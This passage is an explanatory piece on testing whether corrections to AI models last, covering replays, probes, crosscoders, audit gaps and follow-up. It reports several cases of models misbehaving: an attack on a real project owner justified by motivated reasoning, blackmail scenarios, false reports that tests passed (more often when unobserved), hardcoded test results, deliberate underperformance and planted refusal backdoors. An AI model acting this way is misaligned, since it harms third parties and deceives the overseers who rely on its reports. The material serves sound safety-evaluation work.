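The researchers then added a section instructing the model, in its heading, not to attack, and also to undo what it had already done to the owner. Mythos 5 still continued in 3 of 25 runs (12%, with a 95% interval from about 3% to 31%). The instruction therefore stopped most attacks, while the 16 pieces of information had stopped none. Because the researchers kept those 16 edits in place when they added the instruction, the experiment doesn't show how well it would have worked alone. Järviniemi and colleagues note that such an instruction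 would normally come from the user or the company running the model, not from a summary, but they still find it worrying that the model did not always obey.

A message's effect can depend heavily on its position. In Anthropic's replays of a different Mythos 5 incident, a user message restating the limits of the task stopped the model 90% of the time when it was the last thing the model read, but only 40% of the time when three of the model's own turns came after it. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect, and it may help explain why facts buried in a long summary had so little influence.

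### The other models

Most of the other models also continued the attack in cases where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the owner was real, only Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5 showed a clear gap between their answers and their behaviour.

To find out how common such attacks are, Järviniemi and colleagues also wrote 100 new scenarios in which a model gets stuck on a security exercise, and ran each one two to five times per model. The table compares the replay results with the share of new runs in which a model tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider.

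| Model | Replay of the original incident | Tried to deliver harmful code in new scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Continued in every run, even with 16 edits | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Excluded | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Often continued | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Often continued | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Often continued | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Often continued | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | Often continued | 0% |
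| Claude Opus 5.5 | Never continued | 0% |

Anthropic separately replayed the same incident. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of runs from one point in the record, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models.

Järviniemi and colleagues interpret the results as motivated reasoning, in which a model reaches the conclusions that let it carry on with its task. They listed 15 bad arguments that the owner was simulated. The most common, in 90% of Mythos 5's answers, was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which is weak evidence because many human programmers use such files. Mythos 5 used bad arguments more often than any other model tested, including less capable ones from Anthropic, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. They found no clearly bad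 arguments that the owner was real.

As the attack went on, the model also became more confident, without good reason, that the owner was simulated. Another model reviewed the evidence Mythos 5 had seen in 25 runs and judged that it counted against a link between the owner and the exercise in 18 runs, had no bearing in 6, and supported a link in 1.

The researchers suggest that training may have rewarded reasoning that helps to finish tasks, whether or not it is sound, and that Anthropic's safety training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult jobs. They acknowledge that their evidence for both ideas is indirect, since they lack details of how Anthropic trained the model. The experiment is much stronger evidence that ignorance did not cause the attack. If it had, the edits that corrected the model's answers should also have reduced the attacks.

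### Simulated tools and strange histories

Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of the main replay results because it recognised the simulation too often. In 89% of runs in the new scenarios, it stated in its reasoning that its tools were returning made-up results. Recognising a simulation can distort a replay in either direction, since a model may attack more freely if it concludes nobody is real, or hold back if it suspects its conduct is being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues think that holding back for this reason may partly explain why Claude Opus 5.5 did so well.

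Edits can also create a history that would never have occurred naturally. The summary with the instruction not to attack still contained plans for attacking, and Mythos 5 remarked on the contradiction. The apparent author of the new text also matters. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite a study in which models openly corrected a wrong claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when the same words appeared outside their own reasoning, for instance as a user's message.

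Inserting thoughts into a model's reasoning is especially unreliable. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan et al., 2025) found that such edits had small and unstable effects on decisions. It recommends resampling, which means generating the reasoning many times and choosing a version in which the model wrote the thought itself. In scenarios where models blackmail someone, resampling showed that sentences about self-preservation had little influence on the decision, although a reader might well have taken them for the motive. However, passages that contain a certain thought may also differ from the rest in other ways. Changing a fact about the job, such as who can see the log, avoids this problem because the model did not write that text.

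A replay also begins with everything the model has already done. Most of the models in the Mythos 5 study resumed an attack that a different model had planned and started. GPT-5.5 often continued it, but in 500 new runs it never tried to deliver harmful code. The two measures differ because the replays also counted preparation. GPT-5.5 also mostly cited practical obstacles as its reason for not going further in the new scenarios. Even so, a model's readiness to continue another model's attack is poor evidence of how often it would begin one.

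The choice of episode can reverse the result. When Anthropic put Claude Opus 5 at the point where Mythos 5 had committed itself to an attack, Opus 5 declined to continue in every run. At a similar point in the record of Anthropic's internal research model, Opus 5 continued in nearly every run. Anthropic then built new simulated exercises and ran them from the start. Opus 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 31% of runs, compared with 82% for Mythos 5.

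A replay can show what caused the behaviour in one episode, but researchers need many episodes to learn how the AI tends to behave. Single-patient trials in medicine have the same limit. *N‐of‐1 trials in clinical research* advises researchers to consider a series of them if they want results that apply beyond one person.

### Replaying the failure after a correction

To check a correction, the developer returns to the moment of the original failure and runs both the original and the corrected copy from there many times. The first false report should not count against the original copy, because it was selected for being a failure and the original copy may fail less often when rerun (regression to the mean).

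The training may have taught the assistant only the right answer to that one episode, so the developer should then change its details one at a time, starting with those that ought not to matter. With 500 continuations in each cell, the false reports might look like this:

| Version of the moment | Original copy | Corrected copy |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged, with the log hidden from the user | 18% | 3% |
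| User can see the log | 6% | 0.4% |
| Files and functions renamed | 18% | 4% |
| Different programming language | 17% | 11% |
| Different kind of test failure | 19% | 14% |

The correction reduces misreporting by 15 points in the original episode but by only about 5 points in the version with a different kind of failure, with a margin of error of almost 5 on the second figure. Renaming files makes little difference, so the assistant did not simply memorise the text. But it seems to have learned to be honest about only one kind of failure in one language, so the next round of training needs more variety.

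The row with the visible log also shows that the corrected copy still misreports more often when the user can't check, by 2.6 points (95% interval about 1.0 to 4.2). The correction made false reports rarer, but it didn't remove whatever makes the assistant respond to the chance of being caught.

To judge the correction as a whole, the developer should replay many different failures, not just one failure many times, and calculate the improvement in each. If the average improvement across 40 failures is 9 points, with a standard deviation of 12 points between failures, the standard error of that average is 12 ÷ √40, or about 1.9 points. Some of the 40 should come from jobs that were not used in training.

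The developer should also restart some jobs from the beginning. In a replay, the corrected copy inherits the original's work and remarks, perhaps including a promise that everything would be ready by evening. If a corrected assistant would never have made that promise, the replay makes the correction look worse than it is. Only a run from the start could reveal whether the corrected assistant would take a different route and reach a temptation that the original never met.

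## Looking inside the model

Replays can show that the corrected coding assistant still misreports more often when the user can't see the test log, but they can't show what inside the model causes the difference. A developer can look for the cause directly, because all of the model's internal calculations are available as numbers. These measurements are surrogate endpoints, since users depend on the assistant's reports and not on its internal activity. Medical researchers have long known that such endpoints can mislead.

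### Drugs that calmed the heartbeat

In the 1980s, doctors knew that people with many extra heartbeats after a heart attack were unusually likely to die suddenly. They wrote hundreds of thousands of prescriptions for drugs that suppressed the extra beats. Mike Lauer, a cardiologist at the US National Institutes of Health, recalls in NIH's *Be Skeptical About Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints* (2018) that many doctors thought a trial would be unethical because it seemed obvious to them that the drugs worked.

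The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial took patients whose extra heartbeats the drugs could suppress and randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo. After ten months on average, 63 of the 755 patients on flecainide or encainide had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo (3.5%), according to Journal Watch (1991). The drugs suppressed the extra beats, as doctors wanted, but more than doubled the death rate, and the researchers could not explain how.

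A few months before the first results came out, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict condition for surrogates in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989). Among patients with the same surrogate history, the rate of the true outcome must not depend on the treatment. In simplified notation, the condition is P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate). A surrogate that meets it accounts for the treatment's whole effect on the outcome. Extra heartbeats did not meet the condition, because the drugs also affected survival in some other way.

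A measure that correlates strongly with an outcome may still fail to show whether a treatment improves that outcome. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from breast cancer patients who receive drugs before surgery. Patients with no detectable tumour after the drugs later relapse or die at less than half the rate of the others (a hazard ratio of 0.44). But across 12 trials with 11,955 patients, a treatment's effect on how many tumours disappeared explained only about 3% of the variation in its effect on relapse and death. One reason is that patients with milder disease tend to do well on both measures, whatever the treatment. Another is that doctors may treat patients more aggressively when some tumour remains.

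A good surrogate can become unreliable when treatments change. In advanced bowel cancer, treatment effects on the time before the disease progressed explained 98% of the variation in survival effects across ten trials of older drugs. They explained 46% in a later analysis of 22 trials, when patients had more treatments available after progression. Fleming, Garnett and colleagues (2022), in *Innovations in Pediatric Therapeutics Development*, add that short-term measures of tumour growth, which had been widely used to judge chemotherapy, often understate how much immunotherapy prolongs life. An internal measurement is likely to have the same problem when a developer applies it to a new kind of training.

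### Reading, comparing and disturbing

A language model processes text in a series of stages called layers. At each layer, the model represents every word or piece of a word as a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. A probe is a simple formula for reading a property from these numbers. To build one, a researcher records the activations for examples with known answers, such as true and false statements, and finds the weighted sum that best separates the two groups. The same formula can then score activations from new text.

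A probe built from true and false reports could score the coding assistant as it writes "the tests passed". If the score resembles those of known falsehoods, the assistant has probably represented the failure internally rather than misread the log. Running the probe on both copies would show whether this signal has become rarer along with the false reports.

Probes can only find what someone has thought to look for, but a crosscoder can find differences between two models that nobody specified in advance. It learns to describe the activations of both models with one list of features, which are patterns that often correspond to a recognisable topic or behaviour. A feature that is strong in the corrected copy and almost absent from the original may be something the training added, and one with the opposite pattern may be something it removed. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*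 (2026) suggests that such a comparison could have exposed the excessive flattery in an April 2025 update to GPT-4o before its public release.

Such comparisons do find planted changes. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) presents a crosscoder designed for narrow fine-tuning that recovered a relevant feature in all ten model organisms tested. Three other crosscoder methods did so in six, five and four. But the tool itself can produce some of the differences. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a test on artificial data in which the researchers knew what the two models shared. When the tool had 1,024 features for 700 underlying factors, features that seemed to belong to only one model differed from shared ones in how densely they were active. This difference disappeared with 4,096 features for 450 factors.

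Steering tests whether a pattern affects behaviour. If strengthening a feature makes the assistant misreport more, and a random pattern of the same size does not, the feature affects misreporting and isn't just a by-product of it. *Delta-Crosscoder* counted a feature as found only if steering supported it. Steering can't show that a pattern does only one thing, as the overlap between test recognition and refusal showed.

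Developers can also measure how much disturbance it takes to bring the fault back, either by altering the model's activations while it is writing or by changing its weights with a little further training. This can help show whether the correction removed the fault or only suppressed it.

### The audit gap

In *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails* (June 2026), Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues showed that a model can pass both behavioural tests and a probe but fail as soon as someone disturbs its activations. They took three small open models that refuse most harmful requests and trained a copy of each to keep refusing in ordinary use but to comply when a particular small push altered its activations at one middle layer. They use the term "audit gap" for the difference between what ordinary audits can certify and what an intervention reveals.

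In the table, each cell gives the original model first and the altered copy second.

| Measure | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complies with direct harmful requests | 0%, 0% | 2%, 0% | 13%, 5% |
| Complies after a push tailored to the prompt | 3%, 54% | 9%, 86% | 48%, 82% |
| Complies after one fixed push | 0%, 96% | 8%, 83% | 17%, 88% |
| Latent Vulnerability Score | 0.22, 0.56 | 0.23, 0.71 | 0.08, 0.22 |

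The fixed push is close to the one used in training, so its success is unsurprising. The tailored push is better evidence because the program that searched for it was not given the trained direction. Random pushes of the same size produced compliance on at most 12% of prompts, so the altered copies were not simply fragile.

The Latent Vulnerability Score measures how much safety a model loses relative to the size of the push. For each prompt, the score is the fall in a harmlessness rating, S(y) − S(y′), divided by log(1 + size of push) plus a tiny constant, where y is the ordinary answer and y′ is the answer after the push. Any rise in the rating counts as zero. The reported figure is the median over prompts. An openly harmful model scores close to zero because it has little harmlessness to lose, so a low score is reassuring only if the model also behaves well without the push.

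Jiang and colleagues also copied the altered models' middle-layer activations into the original models. The originals then complied with 17%, 55% and 43% of harmful requests, compared with 0%, 2% and 13% when given their own activations. Whatever produced the harmful answers was therefore present in the altered models' activations, even though those models normally refused.

The probe missed this because Jiang and colleagues had built it to distinguish refusals from harmful answers using activations from the replies, and the altered models' replies were refusals. At the last word of the prompt, before the replies began, the middle layers of the altered models resembled those of an openly harmful model, and the activity returned to the safe pattern only near the output. The researchers needed a harmful model for comparison to find this.

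The study proves that such models can exist, but it doesn't show that ordinary training produces them. Among four released models with normal safety training, only Qwen2.5-7B stood out, complying with 16 of 60 requests after a harmful push and 8 after a random one. The weakness also matters to people who can't edit activations. An automated search for text that gets past refusals succeeded on 52% of 25 harmful tasks with the altered Llama, compared with 16% for the original.

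To use this method on the coding assistant, the developer would measure how small a push makes the corrected copy misreport again, then compare the result with a similar model that never had the fault. This comparison is needed because even an unaltered model can fail under a push, as the 48% for the original Qwen shows. The original copy is a poor comparison because it misreports without any push. If the corrected copy fails under a much smaller push than the similar model does, its honesty is probably easier to undo, for instance when a customer fine-tunes it.

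### How deep a lesson goes

A correction could also leave honesty so shallow that an argument or an unfamiliar task is enough to make it fail. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) addressed a similar problem by developing tests of whether a model treats an implanted fact as it treats real knowledge. One false fact was that cakes normally bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They implanted each fact in Llama 3.3 70B in three ways: with a persuasive system prompt, by editing the weights linked to the fact, and by fine-tuning on 40,000 invented documents mixed with as many ordinary web pages.

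To test generality, they gave the model tasks in which the fact mattered only indirectly: writing code for a smart oven, describing the safety rules in a commercial bakery, or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. The prompt and the documents usually led the model to use the false temperature, but editing the weights did not.

To test resistance, researchers told the model that its training had included something false and that it should reason from first principles. They also had another model argue against the implanted fact for four turns. Models trained on documents mostly kept to the fact and sometimes tried to persuade the other model, while prompted models often abandoned it.

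The internal test used a probe trained on 200 true and false statements. For most facts, the probe classified the implanted version as true and the real one as false, both in prompted models and in models trained on documents. A developer relying on this probe alone would therefore have missed that the prompted models, unlike the trained ones, abandoned the implanted facts when challenged.

Slocum and colleagues then ran a harder internal test on a smaller model. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones, added 20 facts they had not implanted, and trained probes on 59 of these 60 facts to classify the remaining one. The probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods, but not the most plausible ones. The invented documents contained more expressions of surprise than ordinary text, and the probes may have picked up traces of this, so the result does not prove that the model disbelieved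 the falsehoods they identified.

Some facts passed one behavioural test and failed another. A model trained to treat gravity as an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

These experiments covered only isolated facts, while a correction usually teaches a habit, but the tests are easy to adapt. To test generality, the developer can check whether the coding assistant also admits to a failed backup or an incomplete data transfer. To test resistance, the developer can have a simulated manager argue over several turns that a minor failure isn't worth mentioning. For the internal test, the developer can use the original assistant's honest reports as the comparison, because it already reported 88% of failures honestly. If the activations behind the corrected copy's newly honest reports differ from those behind the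 original's, the training may have added a separate habit on top of the old one. The activations may also differ only because the training examples had a distinctive style.

### The same fault with different traces

Two models can misbehave equally often for different internal reasons. Kabir and Tiganj (2026), in *Different Paths to Harmful Compliance*, removed the safety behaviour of two open models in three ways. They trained some copies on examples of harmful answers, rewarded others for producing harmful answers, and edited the weights of the rest to suppress refusal. All the resulting models scored above 4.5 on a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5.

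The models trained by reward could still recognise the requests as harmful when asked to assess them. After a reminder to consider safety before answering, the harm score fell from 4.99 to 1.53 for Qwen and from 4.98 to 2.56 for Llama. The same reminder hardly affected the models trained on examples, whose scores fell from 4.54 to 4.29 and from 4.83 to 4.78.

The reward-trained models' internal activity stayed closest to that of the originals, especially in the earlier layers, while training on examples changed activity throughout the model. Kabir and Tiganj tried to repair each model by restoring the original activation pattern linked to refusal. This worked well on models where they had edited that pattern out, partly on reward-trained models, and hardly at all on models trained on examples. A repair or probe aimed at one pattern could therefore be adequate for one faulty model and useless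 for another with the same failure rate.

The training method can matter even when the data are identical. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) examines a persona in Qwen2.5, a group of activation patterns that accompany villainous answers. Fine-tuning a small set of added weights on insecure code moved the model's activity by about 8 units along one of these patterns, while secure code moved it by less than half a unit. But *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that adjusting all the weights on the same insecure code did not activate the persona. A probe for the persona would probably detect the first kind of training and miss the second.

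The same paper reports a result similar to that of the heart drugs. When researchers steered a model away from the persona throughout a harmful fine-tuning run, misalignment rose from about 24% to about 51%, while a random push of the same size lowered it. Removing the activity along the pattern instead reduced misalignment, in one fully fine-tuned model from 21.4% to 9.8%. The increase under steering may have occurred because training worked against the steering and the model kept the overcorrection once the steering stopped. Whatever the cause, a developer who knows that a pattern contributes to a fault can't assume that every method of suppressing it will help.

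### Searching without the answer

Tools for looking inside a model seem more reliable when the people using them already know what is wrong with it. Auditing games remove that advantage. One team plants faults in some models, and another team has to find them without knowing which models are faulty or, in some games, what the fault is.

The results are mixed. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 game in which three of four teams discovered that a model had a hidden tendency to exploit its reward. The UK AI Security Institute and its partners had less success later that year. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes their game with five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on certain tests. After 160 hours, the team looking for them had classified one of the five models correctly. It had missed one underperformer and wrongly flagged the three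 models that performed normally.

The probes did better than reading transcripts, but they also gave false alarms because the opposing team had trained harmless oddities into some models, such as an overuse of double negatives. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, the searchers got two of the five right, while guessing at random would have got two or three right on average. Training on a single correct answer reliably restored the underperforming models' full ability, but it sometimes improved models that hadn't been underperforming too. Five models and one team are too few to say how often the methods fail.

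Sheshadri and colleagues ran a larger comparison on their 56 AuditBench models, using a Claude Haiku 4.5 agent as the investigator. With ordinary conversation alone, the agent identified the hidden fault in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool used another model to write many varied openings for the suspect model to continue, and raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the model. Internal tools raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their fault from documents and received the weaker training against confession. With the stronger training against confession, these tools made the agent slightly worse.

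One failure resembles the coding assistant's problem. In a model that wrote expected test results into its code, an internal tool highlighted features related to the input and output formats of programming contests. This was a useful clue, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for the cheating. The investigator, Haiku 4.5, is a small model by current standards, so a stronger one might have followed the clue.

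A developer checking a correction has an easier task than these investigators, because the developer knows what the fault was, has examples of it and can compare the model with its original checkpoint. However, if the correction mostly worked, what remains of the fault may be harder to detect than a newly planted one.

### Tying the reading to behaviour

Sceptics have good reasons to distrust an internal measurement that shows no fault. A probe for false reports may respond instead to something that usually accompanies them, such as a cheerful tone. The fault may be spread over so many features that none stands out, as may have happened in the models Kabir and Tiganj trained on harmful examples. Or the fault may be somewhere the developer did not look, as in the altered models Jiang and colleagues built.

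The developer can use planted faults to estimate how much a clean reading should lower the probability of a fault. This means training several versions of the assistant to misreport, some often and some only before a deadline, along with harmless versions that have similar quirks of style. If the tool detects 90% of the faulty versions and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones, a clean reading lowers the probability of a fault from 50% to 10%. If it detects only 40% of the faulty versions, with the same rate of false alarms, a clean reading lowers the probability only to 40%. These estimates are probably optimistic because, as Sheshadri and colleagues note, faults planted by narrow fine-tuning may leave more readable traces than faults that arise in ordinary training.

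The developer can also test Prentice's condition directly. In a hypothetical example, a probe flags some of the assistant's reports on failed tests as suspicious, and the developer checks all of them against the logs.

| | Original copy | Corrected copy |
|---|---|---|
| Reports that the probe flags | 15% | 1% |
| Flagged reports that are false | 74% | 74% |
| Unflagged reports that are false | 1% | 4% |
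| All reports that are false | 12% | 4.7% |

The developer would expect from the probe alone that the corrected copy makes false reports about 1.7% of the time (0.01 × 74% + 0.99 × 1%). The true rate is almost three times as high. Unflagged reports are false more often in the corrected copy than in the original, so the correction has changed the assistant in a way the probe doesn't capture. This can happen after training against a probe.

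A probe that passes this check for one correction may still be an unreliable surrogate for the next. Fleming and colleagues recommend plotting a treatment's effect on the surrogate against its effect on the real outcome across many trials. The breast cancer analysis needed 12 trials and almost 12,000 patients. A developer could make 30 corrections of different kinds and strengths, measure each with the probe and the logs, and produce the plot within weeks. Some of the corrections would need to be weak or failed, because 30 successes would show little about whether the probe can detect a failure.

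Developers can record all of a model's internal activity, copy part of it into another model and restore the original state after an experiment, none of which clinicians can do with a patient's brain. Internal measurement is therefore much stronger for models than for people. It is still a surrogate for behaviour until the developer has shown that it predicts behaviour after the kind of training in question.

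When the probe and the logs disagree, the developer should rely on the logs for what happened in the situations tested. If the corrected assistant still makes false reports, the correction hasn't worked, even if the probe no longer detects the old internal signal. If the reports are accurate but the signal remains, the developer should find out which prompts make it strongest and test the assistant on more jobs of that kind.

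## Replacing the follow-up period

The test logs can show that the corrected coding assistant reports failures honestly this week, but not whether it will still do so next year, after customers have connected new tools to it or trained it on their own code. Clinicians and prison researchers have the same doubt about people and deal with it mainly by waiting and measuring again.

### What the years added in prison research

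From 1992, prisons in England and Wales offered men convicted of sexual offences a group therapy course called the Core Sex Offender Treatment Programme. An early evaluation, *Evaluation of a National Prison-Based Treatment Program for Sexual Offenders* (Friendship, Mann and Beech, 2003), compared 647 men who had completed the course with 1,910 others. *Impact evaluation of the prison-based Core Sex Offender Treatment Programme* (Mews, Di Bella and Purver, 2017) reports that 4.6% of the treated men were convicted of a new sexual or violent offence within two years, compared with 8.1% of the others. For sexual offences alone, the rates were 2.6% and 2.8%.

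That last comparison is based on about 17 treated men. Its 95% interval runs from roughly 1.6 points in the programme's favour to 1.2 points against it, so a programme that halved sexual reconvictions could have produced the same result.

Mews and colleagues, at the Ministry of Justice, studied more men for much longer. They compared 2,562 men who had started the course with 13,219 who had not, and followed them for an average of 8.2 years after release. They used 87 recorded facts, such as earlier convictions and sentence length, to calculate how likely each man was to start the course, then matched treated men with untreated men who had been about equally likely to start it. Of the treated men, 10.0% committed a new sexual offence, compared with 8.0% of the matched men.

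The gap was only 0.2 points after two years, but it was 2.1 points among the men whom the researchers could follow for seven. When the researchers left out time the men spent back in prison, the seven-year gap shrank to 1.3 points and was no longer statistically significant.

This doesn't prove that the course did harm, because the records contained little about sexual deviancy, possibly the best predictor of reoffending. If the more deviant men were more likely to get a place, the treated group would have reoffended more whatever the course achieved. Mews and colleagues calculated how strong such a hidden factor would have to be. If it raised the odds of treatment and the odds of reoffending by 48% each, the gap could be due to chance. It would have to raise both by 122% for the result to be compatible with a true reduction of two points. They could not rule out such a factor, and recommended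 considering a randomised trial.

*Evaluating Community Sex Offender Treatment Programs* (Hanson, Broom and Stephenson, 2004) had a cleaner comparison because the treated men were not volunteers. In the 1980s Canada's prison service made weekly treatment compulsory for all sex offenders released in British Columbia. A first evaluation, with less than four years of follow-up, looked promising. After an average of 12 years, 21.1% of the 403 treated men had a new charge or conviction for a sexual offence, compared with 21.8% of the 321 men released before the policy began.

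Waiting longer doesn't help much if the records are poor. In 1999 Michael Seto and Howard Barbaree reported on 283 men treated for sexual offences. Those who scored high on psychopathy and behaved well in treatment were almost four times as likely as the other men to commit a new serious offence after release. One explanation was that these men had learned to please their therapists. *Psychopathy, treatment behavior, and recidivism* (2005) followed the same 283 men for longer, using fuller records from a national police database. Psychopathy still predicted reoffending, but behaviour in treatment no longer did. Further analysis showed that the fuller records, rather than the longer follow-up, had reduced the differences between the groups.

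For the coding assistant, the test logs serve the same purpose as the police database. A developer who counts only the false reports that users complain about will miss the ones that nobody noticed, and may miss more of them in one copy than in the other.

### What waiting measures

Three things happen during a follow-up period. People get more opportunities to fail, so a man whose risk never changes is still more likely to have reoffended after seven years than after two. Their circumstances change, as when supervision ends or a marriage breaks down. And the people themselves change, as they forget what they learned and return to old habits.

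Late failures are common enough to matter. Hanson and colleagues put the average rate of sexual reoffending among untreated men at about 15% after five years and 20% after ten. At those rates, about 6% of the men who have not reoffended after five years do so in the next five.

A follow-up period after human treatment checks for rare failures, relapse over time and the effects of changed circumstances all at once. With a model, a developer can check for these separately. A coding assistant that handles 100,000 jobs a day has more chances to fail in an afternoon than a man on parole has in a decade, so the developer doesn't need to wait years to see rare failures. Fixed weights also don't relapse with time. But the model's users, tools, instructions and saved notes change, and sometimes a customer or the developer trains it further.

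These changes can have a large effect. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more during the life of one OpenAI model than between that model and the next. Some of this variation may come from new instructions and other adjustments OpenAI made after release, so it is hard to say how much came from users.

Models are also replaced too quickly for a long follow-up. OpenAI released the four models in that study over about seven months, roughly one every ten weeks. At that pace, it would release about forty more models during an 8.2-year follow-up of the first.

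Waiting and retesting is therefore much less informative for a model with fixed weights than for a person. A year's wait mostly shows how whatever changed that year affected the model's behavior. A developer can get part of the same information sooner by making the likely changes deliberately and testing the model after each one.

### Where relapse comes back

A corrected fault can return in a model with fixed weights if the model keeps a memory. Suppose a user thanks the coding assistant for a short, cheerful update, and the assistant saves a note that this user likes good news. Forty sessions later it may have a dozen such notes, and may start leaving failed tests out of its updates to this user again, even though its weights haven't changed since release.

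The cause is accumulated use, which a developer can speed up. The developer can run the assistant through 200 sessions with simulated users in a day and measure the rate of false reports after every 20. If the rate rises, the developer can give the saved notes to a fresh copy of the assistant to check whether they are the cause. Using notes from long-standing accounts, with the users' permission, would make the test more realistic.

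A correction can also fail partway through one long task. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training a model to remember them helped it keep behaving well for longer. So a correction tested only on ten-minute jobs could fail in the tenth hour of a longer one.

A model that kept learning as it worked could relapse in the full sense, because its weights would keep changing. A test would describe only the version tested, so the developer would need repeated follow-up, much as a clinician does. Follow-up would still be easier than with patients, because the developer could save a checkpoint every day and, if the fault returned, search the checkpoints for the day it came back.

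In all these cases, follow-up should depend on events more than on dates:

| What changes | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| A tool is added or updated | Replays of past jobs that used similar tools |
| A new group of users arrives | A random sample of their conversations |
| Saved notes accumulate | Tests with notes from long-standing accounts |
| Anyone trains the model further | The full set of tests, on the old and new versions |

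### Forecasting from past conversations

The closest substitute for follow-up before release is deployment simulation, which Williams and colleagues also used to make tests harder to recognise. They took a random sample of an earlier model's conversations and had the new model write the next reply in each. Automated graders checked these replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from sexual content to deceiving users about tools. The share of replies showing each kind served as the forecast of its rate after release. The same graders then checked the released model's real conversations, so the forecast could be compared with the actual rates.

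Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations in all. They compared the simulation's forecasts with a standard OpenAI test made up of prompts that had caused misbehaviour before. In 13 comparisons, the real rate of a fault rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them (92%) and the standard test in 7 (54%). Three of the standard test's six misses concerned extremist content, where it found no failures in any model and so could not show a change.

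For GPT-5.4, the researchers also compared the simulation with a much cruder forecast, which assumed that every fault would stay as common as it had been in the previous model. This forecast was harder to beat. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 faults, but its average score was no better. The simulation had seemed slightly better until the researchers corrected a copying error in one of the old rates.

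This matters less for a correction, because a correction is supposed to cause a large change. The simulation was closer to the new rate than the old rate was for 8 of the 11 faults whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. A developer might therefore rely on the simulation for the fault being corrected but distrust small changes it predicts in other faults.

The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", a fault much like the coding assistant's, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

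To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer its own users' conversations in the simulator. The simulator did not reproduce the rates in real use, as a perfect one would have, and this mismatch accounted for most of the largest errors. Using conversations from an older model contributed less to the errors. Without the mismatch, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. OpenAI suspects the main cause of the mismatch was a difference in the software used to generate replies, which it has since fixed.

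A developer can run the same check before releasing a correction, because the original model is already in use and its real failure rate is known. If the original coding assistant misreports 12% of failed tests in real use but only 4% in the simulator, the simulator understates the failure rate by a factor of three. A forecast of 0.2% for the corrected copy would then be unreliable. Tripling it to 0.6% would give a valid estimate only if the simulator understates the rate by the same factor for both copies.

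The method has other limits. It generated only the next reply, so it did not show how users would respond, although the researchers found little benefit in simulating longer exchanges. The main study left out business customers, OpenAI's coding tool and conversations with attached files. The sampled conversations were with an older model, and people may give a better model harder tasks. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

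OpenAI has since used the method for coding. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it simulated more than 54,000 tasks that its staff had given to its coding agent. Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This is useful evidence of improvement, but the 21-fold miss is a reason not to read such figures as precise rates.

Outsiders don't have a company's private conversations, but they can make less accurate forecasts from public ones. Williams and colleagues tried this with WildChat, a collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Their forecasts missed the real rates by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 using recent private data. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

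### Further training as a durability test

Replaying conversations can't show what happens when someone changes the weights. Fraser and colleagues found that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals. A developer can test for this by training the corrected copy further and seeing whether the fault returns.

When the unwanted behavior returns matters as much as whether it does. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, point out that most tests that apply extra training measure the model only before and after it. A model that stays safe for 400 training steps and then fails would score the same as one that fails at step 50. They instead measured 11 open models every 100 steps while training them to answer dangerous questions about biology.

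The evaluation multiplied a safety score by a capability score at each step *t*, then added up the products over the whole run, ∫ safety(*t*) × capability(*t*) d*t*. Multiplying the scores keeps a broken model from counting as safe. One version of Llama 3 8B with a special defence scored 0.92 for safety but 0.14 for capability, and came last. Some models also got worse and then partly recovered, so a single later measurement could mislead. However, each test had only 100 questions, so some of these changes may be noise.

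For the coding assistant, the developer could fine-tune both copies on a typical customer's code and measure false reports along the way. The results might look like this:

| Examples of customer code | Original copy | Corrected copy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 0.4% |
| 500 | 12% | 1% |
| 2,000 | 11% | 4% |
| 8,000 | 11% | 9% |

In this case, the correction survives light customising but is mostly gone after customising with 8,000 examples. The developer could warn customers about this, or give them examples of honest reporting to mix into their own data.

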